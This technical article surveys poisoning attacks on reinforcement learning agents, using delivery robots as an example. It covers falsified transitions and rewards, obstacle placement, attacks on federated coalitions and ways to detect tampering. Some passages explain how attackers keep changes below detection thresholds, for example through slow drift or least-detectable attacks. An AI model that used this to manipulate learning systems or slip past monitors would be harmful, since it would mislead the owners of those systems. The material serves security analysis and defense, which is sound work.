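The problem is different when a delivery robot learns as it drives, because the attacker has to interfere with one transition after another and the total interference grows with time. To limit it, the attacker leaves everything the target policy does unchanged and tampers only with the alternatives. An intruder who wants the robot to take the long route can obstruct only the short one, and then has to interfere only when the robot tries it. Once the robot has switched, that happens only on occasional exploratory trips. If the plan also depended on making the long route more reliable,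 the intruder would have to help on every long trip for as long as the robot was learning.

This restriction also makes the calculation easier, because the attack no longer changes how often the target policy visits each state or how much each state is worth under that policy. The problem becomes convex and splits into a separate small problem for each state and competing action. For the chain of 100 states, the restricted joint attack took 1.3 seconds instead of 273. Against an agent that plans, however, the restricted attack can require much larger changes, since the restriction rules out some of the smallest changes that would work.

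The 2020 paper also limits how often the agent will deviate from the target. Regret is the reward a learner misses by not having followed the best policy from the start. If the learner experiences the poisoned environment throughout, then over T steps

$$\text{expected share of off-target steps}\ \le\ \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon T}\Big(\text{expected regret}+2\,\lVert V\rVert_\infty\Big).$$

Here μ_max is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target, and the last term is twice the largest absolute state value. Well-designed learners have regret that grows more slowly than T, so the bound shrinks towards zero as T grows. A learner with lower regret therefore has a tighter guarantee of ending up with the attacker's policy. A larger margin also lowers the bound, which gives the attacker a reason to choose one even though it takes more manipulation.

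Rakhsha and colleagues tested this on the chain against UCRL, a learning algorithm with such a regret guarantee, and averaged 20 runs. The attacker used no knowledge of the algorithm. With the restricted attack, UCRL came to follow the target policy and the average cost per step kept falling. When the attacker also changed the target's own transitions or rewards, the total cost rose in proportion to time. They repeated the test with Q-learning. Because it kept exploring at a fixed rate of 0.001, deviations from the target policy and average cost levelled off above zero.

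### Real obstacles and false records

It matters considerably to someone defending a robot whether the short route really fails or someone only makes the robot record a failure. The mathematics is the same in both cases because the learner receives the same next state.

A real obstacle requires no break-in, and its effects are consistent because a robot that gets stuck is still stuck at the next step. Someone who falsifies the next state can report things that never happened, but the records may contradict each other unless the attacker keeps up the deception. For example, one transition might end in a failed delivery and the next start from the customer's door. A detector could look for such contradictions, which real obstacles don't produce.

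The resulting policies also differ in when they become wrong. The long route is the right choice while real obstacles stay in place and becomes a mistake when someone removes them, but a robot trained on false records is wrong to take it from the start.

Some agents learn a model of the transition dynamics and use it to plan ahead, so an attacker can target that model too. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes altering the model's parameters from corrupting the data it learns from, and describes the data attack as more realistic. Small errors in the model can grow as the agent plans further ahead. An intruder who changes the real dynamics could mislead the agent's planning without altering the model or the recorded data, because the data would accurately describe a temporary situation.

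### An attacker who does not know the environment

Unlike the attacker in the 2020 work, a stranger might know only that the short route ends in either a delivery or a failure. That is enough for the transition part of the 2024 attack by Li and colleagues, which works by falsifying records. The attacker needs to know which states can follow each action, but not how likely they are. With probability δ, which the attacker sets separately for each action, they replace the recorded next state with a random choice among the possible ones:

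$$\bar P(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\delta)\,P(s'\mid s,a)+\frac{\delta}{\text{number of possible next states}}.$$

This δ is unrelated to the fraction in the feasibility condition above. Every replacement is something that could have happened, which helps to hide it, but the method has a limited effect. The short route's true success rate is 0.9, and the replaced records show success half the time. To make the route look 60% reliable, the attacker has to replace 75% of the records. Even replacing all of them can't make it look less than 50% reliable, so the long route wins by at most 0.10.

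Li and colleagues therefore let the attacker falsify rewards too. The attacker watches the transitions and adjusts both kinds of falsification step by step, without knowing which learning algorithm the agent uses. In the test, a Q-learning agent had to cross a maze. Each move gave a reward of -1, entering a grey cell gave -5, and reaching the goal gave 10. The agent stayed where it was with probability 0.7. Without the attack, it would have started by moving right, but the attacker wanted it to go down, through the grey cells. In five repetitions, the agent learned to go down and assigned this move a value 1.0 higher than the alternative, which was the margin the attacker had set.

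The attacker raised the recorded reward for going down and lowered the one for going right. When the researchers penalized falsified transitions more heavily, the attack relied more on falsified rewards. The experiment shows that an attacker who can rewrite records does not need the transition probabilities. However, the simulator produced one transition for every state and action in every iteration, while a robot on the road produces one continuous sequence, which the attacker would have to keep consistent.

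Xu (2023), in *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, studies changes to the real dynamics. The attacker adjusts what Xu calls environment hyper-parameters, physical factors that determine how the environment responds. In the main experiment, an agent crosses 16 cells of hilly ground. Its chance of moving to the next cell depends on the difference in height, so changing the terrain changes the transition probabilities. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 1, and the attacker wants the agent to reach the goal by a particular path.

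The attacker is also a learning agent. At intervals, it observes the victim's policy and the terrain, changes some of the heights, and lets the victim train again. It tries to minimize a combination of the victim's distance from the desired policy and the terrain's distance from its natural shape. The victim took the desired action in close to 100% of the cells on the desired path, compared with 40% under a published attack that falsified rewards. A version of the reward attack that could also freeze parts of the victim's value table reached 85%. On this task, changing the environment worked better than changing the rewards. This is consistent with the theory, which shows that an unrestricted reward attack exists but not that a particular method will find it while the agent learns.

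Xu then gave the attacker progressively less information about its victim. The attacker trained on a substitute agent, then attacked victims that used other algorithms. Three strategies, trained separately against Q-learning, Sarsa and Monte Carlo learners, each reached at least 90% success against all three kinds of learner within 500 training episodes. When the attacker could not see the victim's policy either, it inferred the policy from the victim's movements and succeeded more slowly. One strategy also worked on 15 learners, each in its own environment and sharing nothing with the others. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes later work by Bector and colleagues that poisons the environment of several agents collectively.

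In all these tests, the attacker still had a full model of the environment. Xu's second attack removes that assumption too. The attacker knows neither the dynamics nor how the hyper-parameters affect them, and sees only the victim's sequence of states and actions. A neural network compresses this sequence into a short summary, which the attacker uses to decide what to change next. On hilly ground with 36 cells, this attack performed about as well as the fully informed one. It also worked against two deep-learning algorithms in a simulated moon landing, where the states are continuous.

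Li and colleagues object that the published version of this second attack gives no workable way to change the hyper-parameters. The objection has some merit outside a simulator. In Xu's experiments, the attacker can reset the terrain between training periods and practise as often as necessary. On a real delivery route, an attacker could perhaps place ramps, loose gravel or barriers, but each trial would take time and might attract attention. The results show that an attacker needs to know little if they can change the terrain at will and practise beforehand.

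### An attacker who can only act as another agent

Mohammadi and colleagues restrict the attacker further, so that it can't edit rewards or transition probabilities and only controls another agent in the same environment. The attacker makes this agent depart from its usual policy, which changes how the environment responds to the victim. This indirect influence is why the attack is called implicit poisoning. They measure the attacker's effort by how far the agent it controls departs from its usual policy.

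The paper illustrates the limits with a one-step game. The other agent plays a or b. The victim earns 1 for matching it, 0 for failing to match, and a fixed amount r for doing nothing. Normally the other agent always plays a, so the victim does too. An attacker who wants the victim to do nothing should make the other agent unpredictable, but even if that agent plays a and b with equal probability, guessing earns the victim 0.5 on average. The attack therefore works only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. An attacker who could set rewards would raise r to 1 + ε.

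In the two-route example, the attacker might control a second robot. If that robot completely blocks the short route when it stands there, doing so on a third of the trips cuts the success rate from 0.9 to 0.6. If the first robot can usually squeeze past and still succeeds 80% of the time, the short route earns 0.40 even when the second robot never leaves. This is more than the long route's 0.35, so the attack is impossible.

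In general, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. They also give a lower limit on the cost of any attack that does exist:

$$\text{cost}\ \ge\ \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{\lVert\chi_0\rVert_\infty}{\lVert R\rVert_\infty+\gamma\lVert V\rVert_\infty}.$$

The numerator on the right is the target policy's greatest disadvantage before the attack, similar to the deduction in the reward attack with the margin set to zero. The denominator contains the largest absolute reward and state value. The worse the target policy is than a neighbouring policy, relative to these values, the further the other agent has to deviate from its usual behaviour. The paper gives an upper limit only for special cases, such as when the other agent affects the victim's rewards but not which states it moves to.

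NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and researchers found attacks in four simulated tasks. In a two-agent version of the nine-state navigation task, the victim moved reliably and earned a reward when both agents chose the same direction. The attacker's agent normally went left, and the attacker wanted the victim to go right in every state. In an inventory task, the victim decided how many items a warehouse should buy, up to nine at a time. The attacker controlled demand and wanted the victim to restock to seven. This example fits an outsider particularly well because customers can influence demand without access to the warehouse's systems.

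For these two tasks, the researchers used a search that changes the attacker's policy in small steps and accounts for cost. It could find much lower-cost attacks than simpler versions that ignored cost or took large steps. They also let the other agent follow the attacker's policy only part of the time. As the attacker's influence decreased, the cost of the attack rose until the search found no solution.

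The two remaining tasks had continuous states and neural-network policies. The victim earned more the closer it was to a goal, and the attacker tried to make it stop some distance away. After five attackers were trained, five new victims were trained against each. When success was weighted heavily enough relative to cost, the trained attackers got the victims closer to the target policy than simple rules did. In the task on a line, where one agent can block the other, a hand-written rule of moving to the target position had about the same cost as the trained attackers. A coalition should therefore not assume that blocking a robot requires a sophisticated algorithm.

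The other agent can also help the victim at the right moment. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) studies opponents that come from an untrusted supplier, including a policy trained to lose as quickly as possible. In the video game Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it moves its head into the opponent's fist, and in Surround it drives into the nearest wall. The victim's rewards are real, but the opponent has arranged them. A second delivery robot could similarly make a route look better by clearing the way, which would give an attacker some ability to improve routes that placing obstacles does not.

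### An agent that knows about the attack

Most of these attacks assume that the victim trusts its experience. If the robot's owners know that an intruder always makes a 90% route look like a 60% one and vice versa, they can reverse the result. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, prevent this by making the attack random. Before training, the attacker draws one set of false dynamics from a specially designed distribution and uses it throughout.

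If the short route is equally likely to be 90% or 60% reliable, the intruder tosses a coin to decide which of the two rates the robot will see. Even if the owners know about the coin toss, they can't learn the true rate from what the robot observes. They have to use the average of 75%, which gives 0.375 per step and favours the short route. Half the time the true rate is 60%, and they lose 0.05 per step compared with the long route, so the expected loss is 0.025 per step.

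Lu and colleagues prove that, in general, this loss is at least the smallest loss from using a wrong policy, multiplied by the probability that the best possible guess about the true dynamics is wrong. In the example, this gives 0.05 × 0.5, which is again 0.025. The result assumes that each possible set of dynamics has its own best policy. In a test with three states, three actions and two equally likely sets of dynamics, the victim lost 44.3% of the value it could have had without the attack.

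One suggested way to carry out the attack is to randomly relabel the states in everything the agent observes. Four states allow 24 arrangements, and the attacker doesn't need to know any transition probabilities, but they do need access to every observation to falsify it. To get the same effect by changing the physical environment, an intruder must be able to make bad routes look good as well as good routes look bad. If they can only place obstacles, a route that looks 90% reliable is at least that reliable, and the owners can trust it. The attack also depends on the agent having no other source of information. A few trips that the intruder did not expect, or reports from a robot they cannot reach, could reveal which dynamics are real.

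## How one manipulated environment affects the shared policy

When a robot learns alone, a manipulated environment affects only that robot. A coalition dilutes the effect but spreads it to the other members. Suppose ten robots deliver parcels by the two routes from the previous section, each in its own district. The short route succeeds with probability 0.9 and the long one with probability 0.7. The robots use Q-learning and have already learned these values, and the coordinator weights the robots equally. Then an intruder completely blocks the short route in one district.

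If the reward for delivering a parcel is 1, every robot starts the next round with an estimate of 0.9 for the short route. The blocked robot tries the route and fails, which lowers its estimate to 0.81 at a learning rate of 0.1. The other nine stay at 0.9 on average. The coordinator averages the ten tables and sends back 0.891. After one round, the other nine robots have a lower estimate for the short route, even though it works as well for them as before.

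In later rounds, the blocked robot keeps lowering the estimate while the other nine raise it. If every robot tries the short route once per round, the estimate moves a tenth of the way each round toward 0.81, the average of the ten success rates. Since 0.81 is still above 0.7, the coalition keeps using the short route. With two blocked districts, the estimate settles at 0.72, which is also above 0.7. With three, it settles at 0.63, so all ten robots switch to the long route.

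### The share of environments an attacker needs

This averaging of success rates is a case of a general result. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity*, studied n agents with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition dynamics. They proved that if the agents regularly average their Q-tables, the tables converge to the best values for an imaginary environment with the average transition probabilities:

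$$\bar P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i(s'\mid s,a).$$

When the agents average after every update, they all start the next update from the same table, so averaging their n updates gives the same result as one update with the averaged probabilities. The proof also covers several local updates per round, provided that the learning rate falls over time.

Each environment therefore contributes 1/n of the average. Suppose an intruder reduces the success rate of the short route from 0.9 to 0.6 for a share f of the robots. The coalition prefers the long route once

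$$0.9-0.3f<0.7,\quad\text{so}\quad f>\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If the short route never succeeds for the affected robots, the condition becomes 0.9(1 − f) < 0.7, or f > 2/9. Because robots come in whole numbers, the attacker needs the following:

| Robots in the coalition | Affected robots needed if the short route still succeeds 60% of the time | Affected robots needed if it never succeeds |
|---|---|---|
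| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 | 21 | 7 |
| 100 | 67 | 23 |

Obstacles that would change the policy of a robot learning alone may thus leave a coalition's shared policy unchanged. An intruder can also mix partial and complete blocks, as long as the reductions in success rate add up to more than 0.2 per coalition member. For ten robots, the total has to exceed 2, and no single robot can contribute more than 0.9. If the robots have unequal weights, the effect depends on the affected robots' share of the total weight instead of their share of the coalition, so a robot with a large weight is a better target. An obstacle on a shared street counts once for each robot that uses the street.

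The same thresholds apply to the policy-gradient method if each robot takes one gradient step per round. When the robots choose the short route with probability p, a policy with one parameter in the logistic form has an average combined gradient of

$$p(1-p)\,(0.2-0.3f).$$

The second factor turns negative at two thirds, whatever the value of p.

### Who pays for the average

Jin and colleagues point out that no single policy can be best in every environment if the environments differ. An attacker can exploit this even below the threshold. If one district out of ten is blocked, the coalition keeps taking the short route, so the blocked robot fails on every trip and earns nothing. Alone, it would have learned to take the long route and earned 0.35 per step. Dilution protects the other nine robots, which still earn 0.45, but it harms the blocked one. An attacker who wants to disable one particular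 robot may therefore find it easier if that robot is in a coalition.

With three blocked districts, all ten robots take the long route and earn 0.35 per step. The three affected robots would earn nothing on the short route, so the loss now falls on the other seven, which each earn 0.10 less than they would on the short route. Average income across all ten is 0.035 per step higher than if they had kept to the short route, so the shared policy is the right one as long as the blocks stay in place. If the intruder removes them, all ten robots may keep to the long route for a while, because even the seven that never met an obstacle have stopped testing the short one regularly.

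### Where the averaged environment misleads

In an average, a permanent obstacle in one district looks the same as a small chance of failure in every district. This doesn't matter in the two-route example, but it does when a robot can try again. Suppose two robots each have gates A and B, and an intruder keeps gate B shut for one and gate A shut for the other. After each failed attempt, the robot returns to its starting point and the delivery loses a tenth of its value.

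If both robots always choose A, one delivers immediately and the other never does, so their average value is 0.5. In the averaged environment, gate A is open half the time on every attempt, so always choosing it is worth about 0.91. The averaged environment therefore overstates the robots' actual average value. This contradicts Jin and colleagues' lemma that it never does, although their convergence result doesn't depend on that lemma.

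The two robots would do better to toss a coin before each attempt, which actually gives both of them 0.91. As in this example, Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2025) find in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* that the best shared policy may have to be random, although a single agent always has a best policy that is not random. An intruder who creates differences between environments can therefore force a coalition to choose between a random policy and one that fails some of its members.

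Labbi and colleagues also prove that the federated policy-gradient method comes close to the best possible average value. The remaining gap depends on how much the environments differ, measured as the largest difference between any two members' environments. Reducing one robot's success rate from 0.9 to 0.6 raises this measure from 0 to 0.6, whether the coalition has four members or a hundred. One intruder can therefore weaken the guarantee in a coalition of any size, though the policy doesn't necessarily get worse.

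Differences between environments can also slow down learning. *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments* (Wang, Yang and Su, 2024) analyses agents that learn from samples and average their tables after every E updates. The error still shrinks to zero, but when the environments differ and E is greater than 1, the error after T updates is at least a constant times E/((1 − γ)T) for a wide range of learning rates. Reaching a given accuracy eventually takes about E times as many samples as it would if the agents averaged after every update. An intruder who affects too few robots to change the final policy may therefore still delay it, especially if the coalition communicates rarely to save bandwidth.

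Applying these results in practice requires some caution. Jin and colleagues assume that each agent knows its transition probabilities, and Wang and colleagues let each agent sample every action in every state at each step, which a robot on the road cannot do. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most convergence results for differing environments also assume a tabular representation, whereas modern systems use neural networks. In a neural network, a parameter change caused by one junction can affect decisions at others. The thresholds of two thirds and two ninths, though exact for the example, are only a rough guide for a real coalition.

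### An attack designed for federations

The best-known attack on federated reinforcement learning reduces this dilution by choosing false rewards carefully. Ma and colleagues formulate it as a two-level optimisation problem. On the upper level, the attacker chooses false observations for one or more agents to make the final shared policy either as bad as possible or as close as possible to a target policy. On the lower level, all agents train as usual on their data, and the coordinator combines their updates. A budget ε limits how far the false observations can differ from the true ones.

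The attacker cannot solve this problem exactly, because that would require knowing the other agents' future data. They see only their own agent's experience and the shared model. The attack therefore takes the most damaging step available at each local update. If J is the agent's training objective and r its sequence of rewards, the false rewards are

$$\hat r=r-\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_r J}{\lVert\nabla_r J\rVert}.$$

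The fraction is the direction of change in the rewards that raises J fastest, and the minus sign reverses it so that J falls. The budget applies to the whole sequence of rewards, so changing each of 100 rewards by 0.1 uses a budget of 1.

If the agents also share a critic, the attacker keeps a private critic trained on the true rewards alongside the public one it sends to the coordinator. At the start of each round, the attacker replaces the public critic with the shared one but continues training the private critic from where it left off. This gives the attacker an accurate estimate of each state's value. When Ma and colleagues used a single critic for both purposes, the attack did less damage.

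They prove that the attack can reduce the coalition's performance under these assumptions:

- Each agent takes one local step per round.
- Only one agent is poisoned, and only in the latest round.
- The coordinator takes a plain average.
- The coalition's performance changes smoothly with the poisoned agent's rewards, with a constant L_r that limits the curvature.

With n agents and a learning rate of λ, the proof compares performance after the poisoned round, Ĵ, with what it would have been without poisoning, J:

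$$\hat J\le J-\frac{\varepsilon\lambda B}{n}+\frac{L_r\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

B measures whether the change in one agent's rewards pushes the shared parameters in a direction that harms the whole coalition. The theorem requires B to be positive. Ma and colleagues show that this holds in a simplified case with identical environments, but it need not hold in general. If B is positive and the budget is below 2λB/(nL_r), the attack is certain to do some damage.

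The guarantee gets weaker as the coalition grows. With B and L_r fixed, the largest guaranteed loss is λ²B²/(2n²L_r), so doubling the number of agents cuts it to a quarter. (The theorem as printed seems to omit a factor of L_r, which doesn't affect this scaling.) In practice, L_r may also fall in a larger coalition, because one agent's rewards have less influence on the shared model. An attacker could then offset some of the dilution with a larger budget, as the experiments suggest.

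### One attacker among three or four agents

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on standard simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Training lasted 200 rounds, with one poisoned agent and a budget of 1. Their 2023 paper reports 50 local steps per round, but the extended version, *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* by Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024), reports 5. After each round, they measured the shared policy's average reward over 100 test episodes.

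The experiments used two training algorithms. Vanilla policy gradient (VPG) learns directly from the rewards of each episode, as in the robot's gradient calculation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a critic and limits how far each update can move the policy. With VPG, one attacker could degrade a coalition of four in pole balancing and in a hopping task, and a coalition of three in two other tasks. The attack failed with five agents in pole balancing. The limits were similar with PPO, at three agents in one task and four in the others.

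The main difference was that the poisoned coalition fell behind the clean one after fewer rounds with PPO than with VPG. Ma and colleagues attribute this to PPO's critic, which reduces the noise in the gradients and so lets the attacker aim the false rewards better. Cruder attacks had little effect on PPO, including random changes to the rewards and a federated version of the earlier attack by Sun and colleagues. With VPG, the damage was clear in pole balancing but much less so in a related task with an inverted pendulum, where rewards varied a lot even without an attack.

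In larger coalitions, the share of poisoned agents mattered more than their number. In pole balancing with VPG, poisoning one agent in four remained effective as the coalition grew from 4 agents to 100. This share is close to the two ninths in the delivery example only by coincidence, because the two figures depend on different tasks and kinds of manipulation.

A single attacker could also affect 100 agents, but this took a budget of 100. In a pole-balancing episode of 300 steps, that budget can change every reward by nearly 6, although the true reward for each step is only 1. An intruder who changes transitions cannot scale up the attack in the same way, because blocking a route can reduce its success rate only to zero. This limits how much one environment can contribute to the average. In the delivery example, one manipulated district cannot redirect five or more equally weighted robots.

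### What an intruder can still do

The 2023 paper's experiments changed rewards but not transitions, although its title refers to "local environment poisoning". The extended version describes the poisoned agent as either a malicious member or a victim of an external attacker. The second description fits an intruder in principle, but the calculated rewards and the extra critic require control of the agent's software or a very close substitute for it.

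An intruder without that control can still alter the experience an agent trains on, and honest training and averaging will spread the effects. However, the intruder cannot calculate which changes would do the most harm.

The random attack gives some idea of how much that ability matters. In the 2024 version, it subtracts a random number between 0 and 1 from every reward. Over 100 steps, this typically amounts to a change of nearly 6 by the measure used for the budget, compared with 1 for the calculated attack, but it did much less damage to coalitions trained with PPO. An intruder who understands the task could probably do more damage than the random attack, even without gradients. For example, someone who wants robots to avoid a street would know to block it without calculating a gradient.

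### Choosing the moments that matter

An attacker cannot interfere everywhere all the time, so it matters when interference has the most effect. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied this with 30 simulated agents, ten of them controlled by the attacker, over 261 rounds. The attacker interferes only in states where the current policy does not strongly favor any action, defined as states where its entropy exceeds 90% of the maximum. Entropy is highest when the policy gives every action the same probability. With two actions, the threshold requires each to have a probability between about 32% and 68%.

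The compromised agents behave normally in their environments and calculate an honest update. They then add a change that makes a fixed target action more likely in the selected states. To avoid detection, they scale the result to the length of the honest update and keep every number in it close to its usual range. The attacker does not need to know the other agents' updates or how the coordinator combines them.

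The main comparison used a task in which the agent lands a simulated spacecraft and a score of 200 counts as success. The agents formed five groups, each with a filter against suspicious updates, and the five resulting policies voted on every action. Without an attack, the three runs scored between 212 and 245. Zheng and Chen kept the method of constructing the false update the same and varied only the choice of states:

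| States selected | Share of states | Loss of score in the three runs | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided states | 5.7% | 148, 137, 371 | 219 |
| Random states | 7.2% | 198, 59, 91 | 116 |
| Random states | 15% | −16, 50, 274 | 103 |
| Every state | 100% | −4, 37, 50 | 27 |

Interfering in every state did the least damage, probably because the attacker scales every false update to the same length, so including more states leaves less change for each one. It is less certain that targeting undecided states does more damage than targeting random ones, because the comparison rests on three runs and random selection did more damage in one of them.

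Logs from one attacked run show how a few states can matter so much. As the spacecraft descended, two of the five policies voted to fire the main engine, two to do nothing and one to fire a side engine. The tie-break resulted in no action, the craft picked up speed, and it later crashed. Such ties occurred in 38% of decisions under attack and 8% without an attack.

The results varied in other settings. Without groups and with plain averaging, the attacked coalition scored 57 points higher than the clean one in the landing task but 351 points lower in the task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. In pole balancing with plain averaging, the attack had almost no effect, with or without groups. It also transferred poorly to a version of the landing task with continuous controls, where the attacker's measure of indecision no longer singled out particular states. From a separate test, Zheng and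 Chen report that small disturbances change the policy more in states where it is undecided, but the medians they give, up to 1.74, exceed the maximum of 1 that their definition allows.

This attacker is effectively an insider, since they rewrite the updates of a third of the coalition. An intruder can't do that, but may be able to use the same idea. In the formula for the delivery robots, the factor p(1 − p) is about five times as large when the robots choose each route half the time as when they take the short route on 95% of trips, so the same obstacle moves the policy about five times as far. Someone watching the depot could estimate p by counting how many robots go each way. However, timing affects only the speed of the change in this example, and the intruder still has to reach more than two thirds or two ninths of the robots to reverse the choice.

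### The missing experiment

A limited search found no study that manipulates only the transition dynamics in some federation members' environments and measures the effect on the shared policy. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Xu's attack on transition dynamics, which does not involve a federation, and an attack on federations by Ma and colleagues, which changes rewards.

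The closest evidence comes from Tun and colleagues' broken-motor test, in which one defective robot out of eight reduced an equally weighted coalition's successes by a fifth. An obstacle placed to mislead a robot might do more or less damage than random motor commands. Researchers could use the same simulator to help settle this by moving the pillars in one robot's arena to steer the shared policy towards a chosen route, then repeating the test with two, three and four arenas.

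## Checking whether an environment has been manipulated

An intruder's tampering is easiest to see in the affected robot's transitions. Training condenses those transitions into an update, and the coordinator then averages that update with others, so less evidence remains at each stage. A coalition should therefore examine transitions before updates.

| Check | Who can run it | What agents have to share |
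|---|---|---|
| Compare recent transitions with a trusted record of the same environment | Each agent | Nothing |
| Compare environments across agents | The coordinator, or the members together | Success counts for each kind of route |
| Test the policy in a clean environment | Anyone with the policy and a test environment | The shared policy, or each agent's own policy to trace the source |
| Inspect updates | The coordinator | Individual updates |

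In the experiments below, the detectors that monitor agents during training are tested only on natural changes, such as stronger gravity or a broken joint. The deliberate attackers either target policies that have finished training or are dishonest members of the coalition.

### Comparing transitions with a trusted record

Suppose a robot's owner knows from an earlier record that the short route succeeds 90% of the time. To notice a fall from a rate p₀ to a rate p₁, the owner needs roughly

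$$n=\left(\frac{2.33\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+1.64\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

trips. The constants 2.33 and 1.64 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 1% false-alarm rate and 95% detection. For a fall to 0.6, the answer is about 26 trips, with an alarm if seven or more of them fail. (The exact rates for this rule are 1.2% and 94%.) For a fall to 0.88, it is about 3,800. These figures treat the 90% as exact. If the record contains no more trips than the recent sample, each needs about 63 trips to reveal the fall to 0.6.

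The smallest change that works is also the one that takes longest to notice, but the routes' success rates limit how small it can be. To make a single robot prefer a long route that succeeds 70% of the time, the attacker has to push the short route's success rate below 70%, and the owner can notice a fall to 69% in about 49 trips. If the long route succeeded 89% of the time, a fall to 88% on the short route would be enough and might go unnoticed for years. The owner would then lose only one delivery in a hundred, but the attack could still matter if the attacker wanted the robots to pass a particular door.

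Averaging across a coalition helps the defender because an intruder who can reach only three of ten robots has to cut those robots' success rates to about 0.23 to redirect the coalition. An alarm triggered by three failures in five trips would detect this 92% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%.

Testing more routes makes a false alarm more likely. An owner who tests 100 unchanged routes every week at the 1% level will get one false alarm a week on average, and has a 63% chance of at least one in any given week. To keep that chance to 1%, the owner must test each route at the 0.01% level. Detecting the fall to 0.6 then takes about 41 trips, and detecting the fall to 0.88 takes about 6,800.

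### Checking after every trip

Repeated looks at the same route also raise the false-alarm rate, so continuous monitoring needs a different test. The usual choice is CUSUM, a running score that rises after transitions typical of a changed environment and falls after normal ones, but never below zero:

$$W_t=\max\left(0,\;W_{t-1}+\log\frac{p_1(s'\mid s,a)}{p_0(s'\mid s,a)}\right).$$

If the test compares success rates of 0.6 and 0.9, each failure adds 1.39 to the score and each success subtracts 0.41. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) uses the classical result that a threshold of |log α| keeps the false alarm rate at or below α per step. The expected delay is roughly |log α| divided by the score's average rise per step after the change. At one false alarm per 100,000 trips, the threshold is 11.5, and the test detects a fall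 to 0.6 after about 37 trips. A test tuned to a fall to 0.88 would take about 5,500 trips to detect it.

A score tuned to 0.6 still falls on average while the true success rate is above 0.77, so an intruder who lowers the rate only to 0.8 would rarely set it off.

Alegre and colleagues tested their method on a simulated running robot, using neural networks to predict its transitions. The method detected faulty joints and new target speeds within a few steps, but classified a headwind as normal because the wind barely changed the transitions. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) applied CUSUM to the prediction errors of a walking robot's learned model. In three runs, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no false alarms beforehand. However, the runs started from the same trained model, so they provide little evidence about the false-alarm rate in general.

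An owner who cannot predict transitions can monitor rewards instead, but these are noisier. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the rewarded target after 20,000 episodes of training two cooperating agents. They compared three detectors in three runs each:

| Signal the detector monitors | Average delay, in episodes | Average false alarms before the change |
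|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards per episode | 18,424 in one run; missed in two | 0 |
| Smoothed rewards | 104 | 298 |
| Variability of the smoothed rewards | 251 | 11 |

The smoothed-reward detector had a short delay, but it raised a false alarm about every 67 episodes, so it would probably have raised an alarm soon after the change anyway. The variability detector raised a false alarm only about every 1,900 episodes, so its delay of 251 episodes is much better evidence that it detected the change.

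False alarms can also do lasting damage if each one leads the agent to start a new model. In *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019), an older method created more than four models of the environment after a single change. The changes used in such tests are often drastic. In simulations for *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each change reversed the effect of an action on transitions or rewards, far more than most intruders would need.

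### Routes the robot no longer takes

A robot that has switched to the long route may take the short one on only one trip in twenty, so collecting 26 short trips would take 520 deliveries. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which the current policy never uses the part of the system that has changed. Ordinary experience contains no information about the change, so the agent has to probe for it.

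For the delivery robot, a probe is a deliberate trip on the short route. If that route's success rate has fallen to 60%, 26 probes result in about 2.6 more failed deliveries than 26 long trips. An intruder who knows when a probe is due can clear the obstacles beforehand, so the owner should choose the times at random and use a robot that looks like the others.

*Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) notes that a separate sensor may provide a quicker check. For example, a contact switch on a gate would show how often the gate is shut, even when no robot goes there.

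### Attackers who try to avoid detection

Russo and Proutiere studied an attacker who alters a trained controller's actions, which changes the transitions that follow (*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, 2021). In a simulated inventory task, their least detectable attack took about three times as long to detect as a conventional attack that did similar damage, even though the CUSUM detector knew the transition probabilities under attack. They also show how to calculate the least detectable attack for a given loss of reward, which a defender could use to find where detection would be slowest.

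In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) falsified what trained agents observed. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 3% caught conventional attacks almost every time but rarely caught those designed to preserve the normal statistics of the observations.

Such concealment is less useful during training. An agent learns its policy from its data, so data with exactly the normal statistics would lead to the normal policy. An intruder who wants a different policy has to change those statistics, and a large enough sample will show the change. This argument depends on having a clean record that covers everything the agent learns from. If the intruder was already manipulating the environment when the owner made the record, the manipulated environment will look normal.

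### Slow drift

Environments also change without an attack, for example because of roadworks, weather or new tenants. A detector can avoid constant false alarms by updating its baseline, but this makes it easier for an intruder to escape detection by changing the environment gradually. Yang's detector compares each prediction error with the last 100 values, which cover 10,000 frames, so that it ignores gradual change. Yang leaves tests on gradual drift to future work.

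Suppose a robot makes 500 short trips a month and its owner compares each month with the one before. An intruder who lowers the success rate by 0.02 a month will probably escape notice, because a drop that small takes thousands of trips to detect. After eleven months, the rate is 0.68 and the long route is better. If the owner compared new trips with the original record instead, about 45 would be enough to reveal the total drop.

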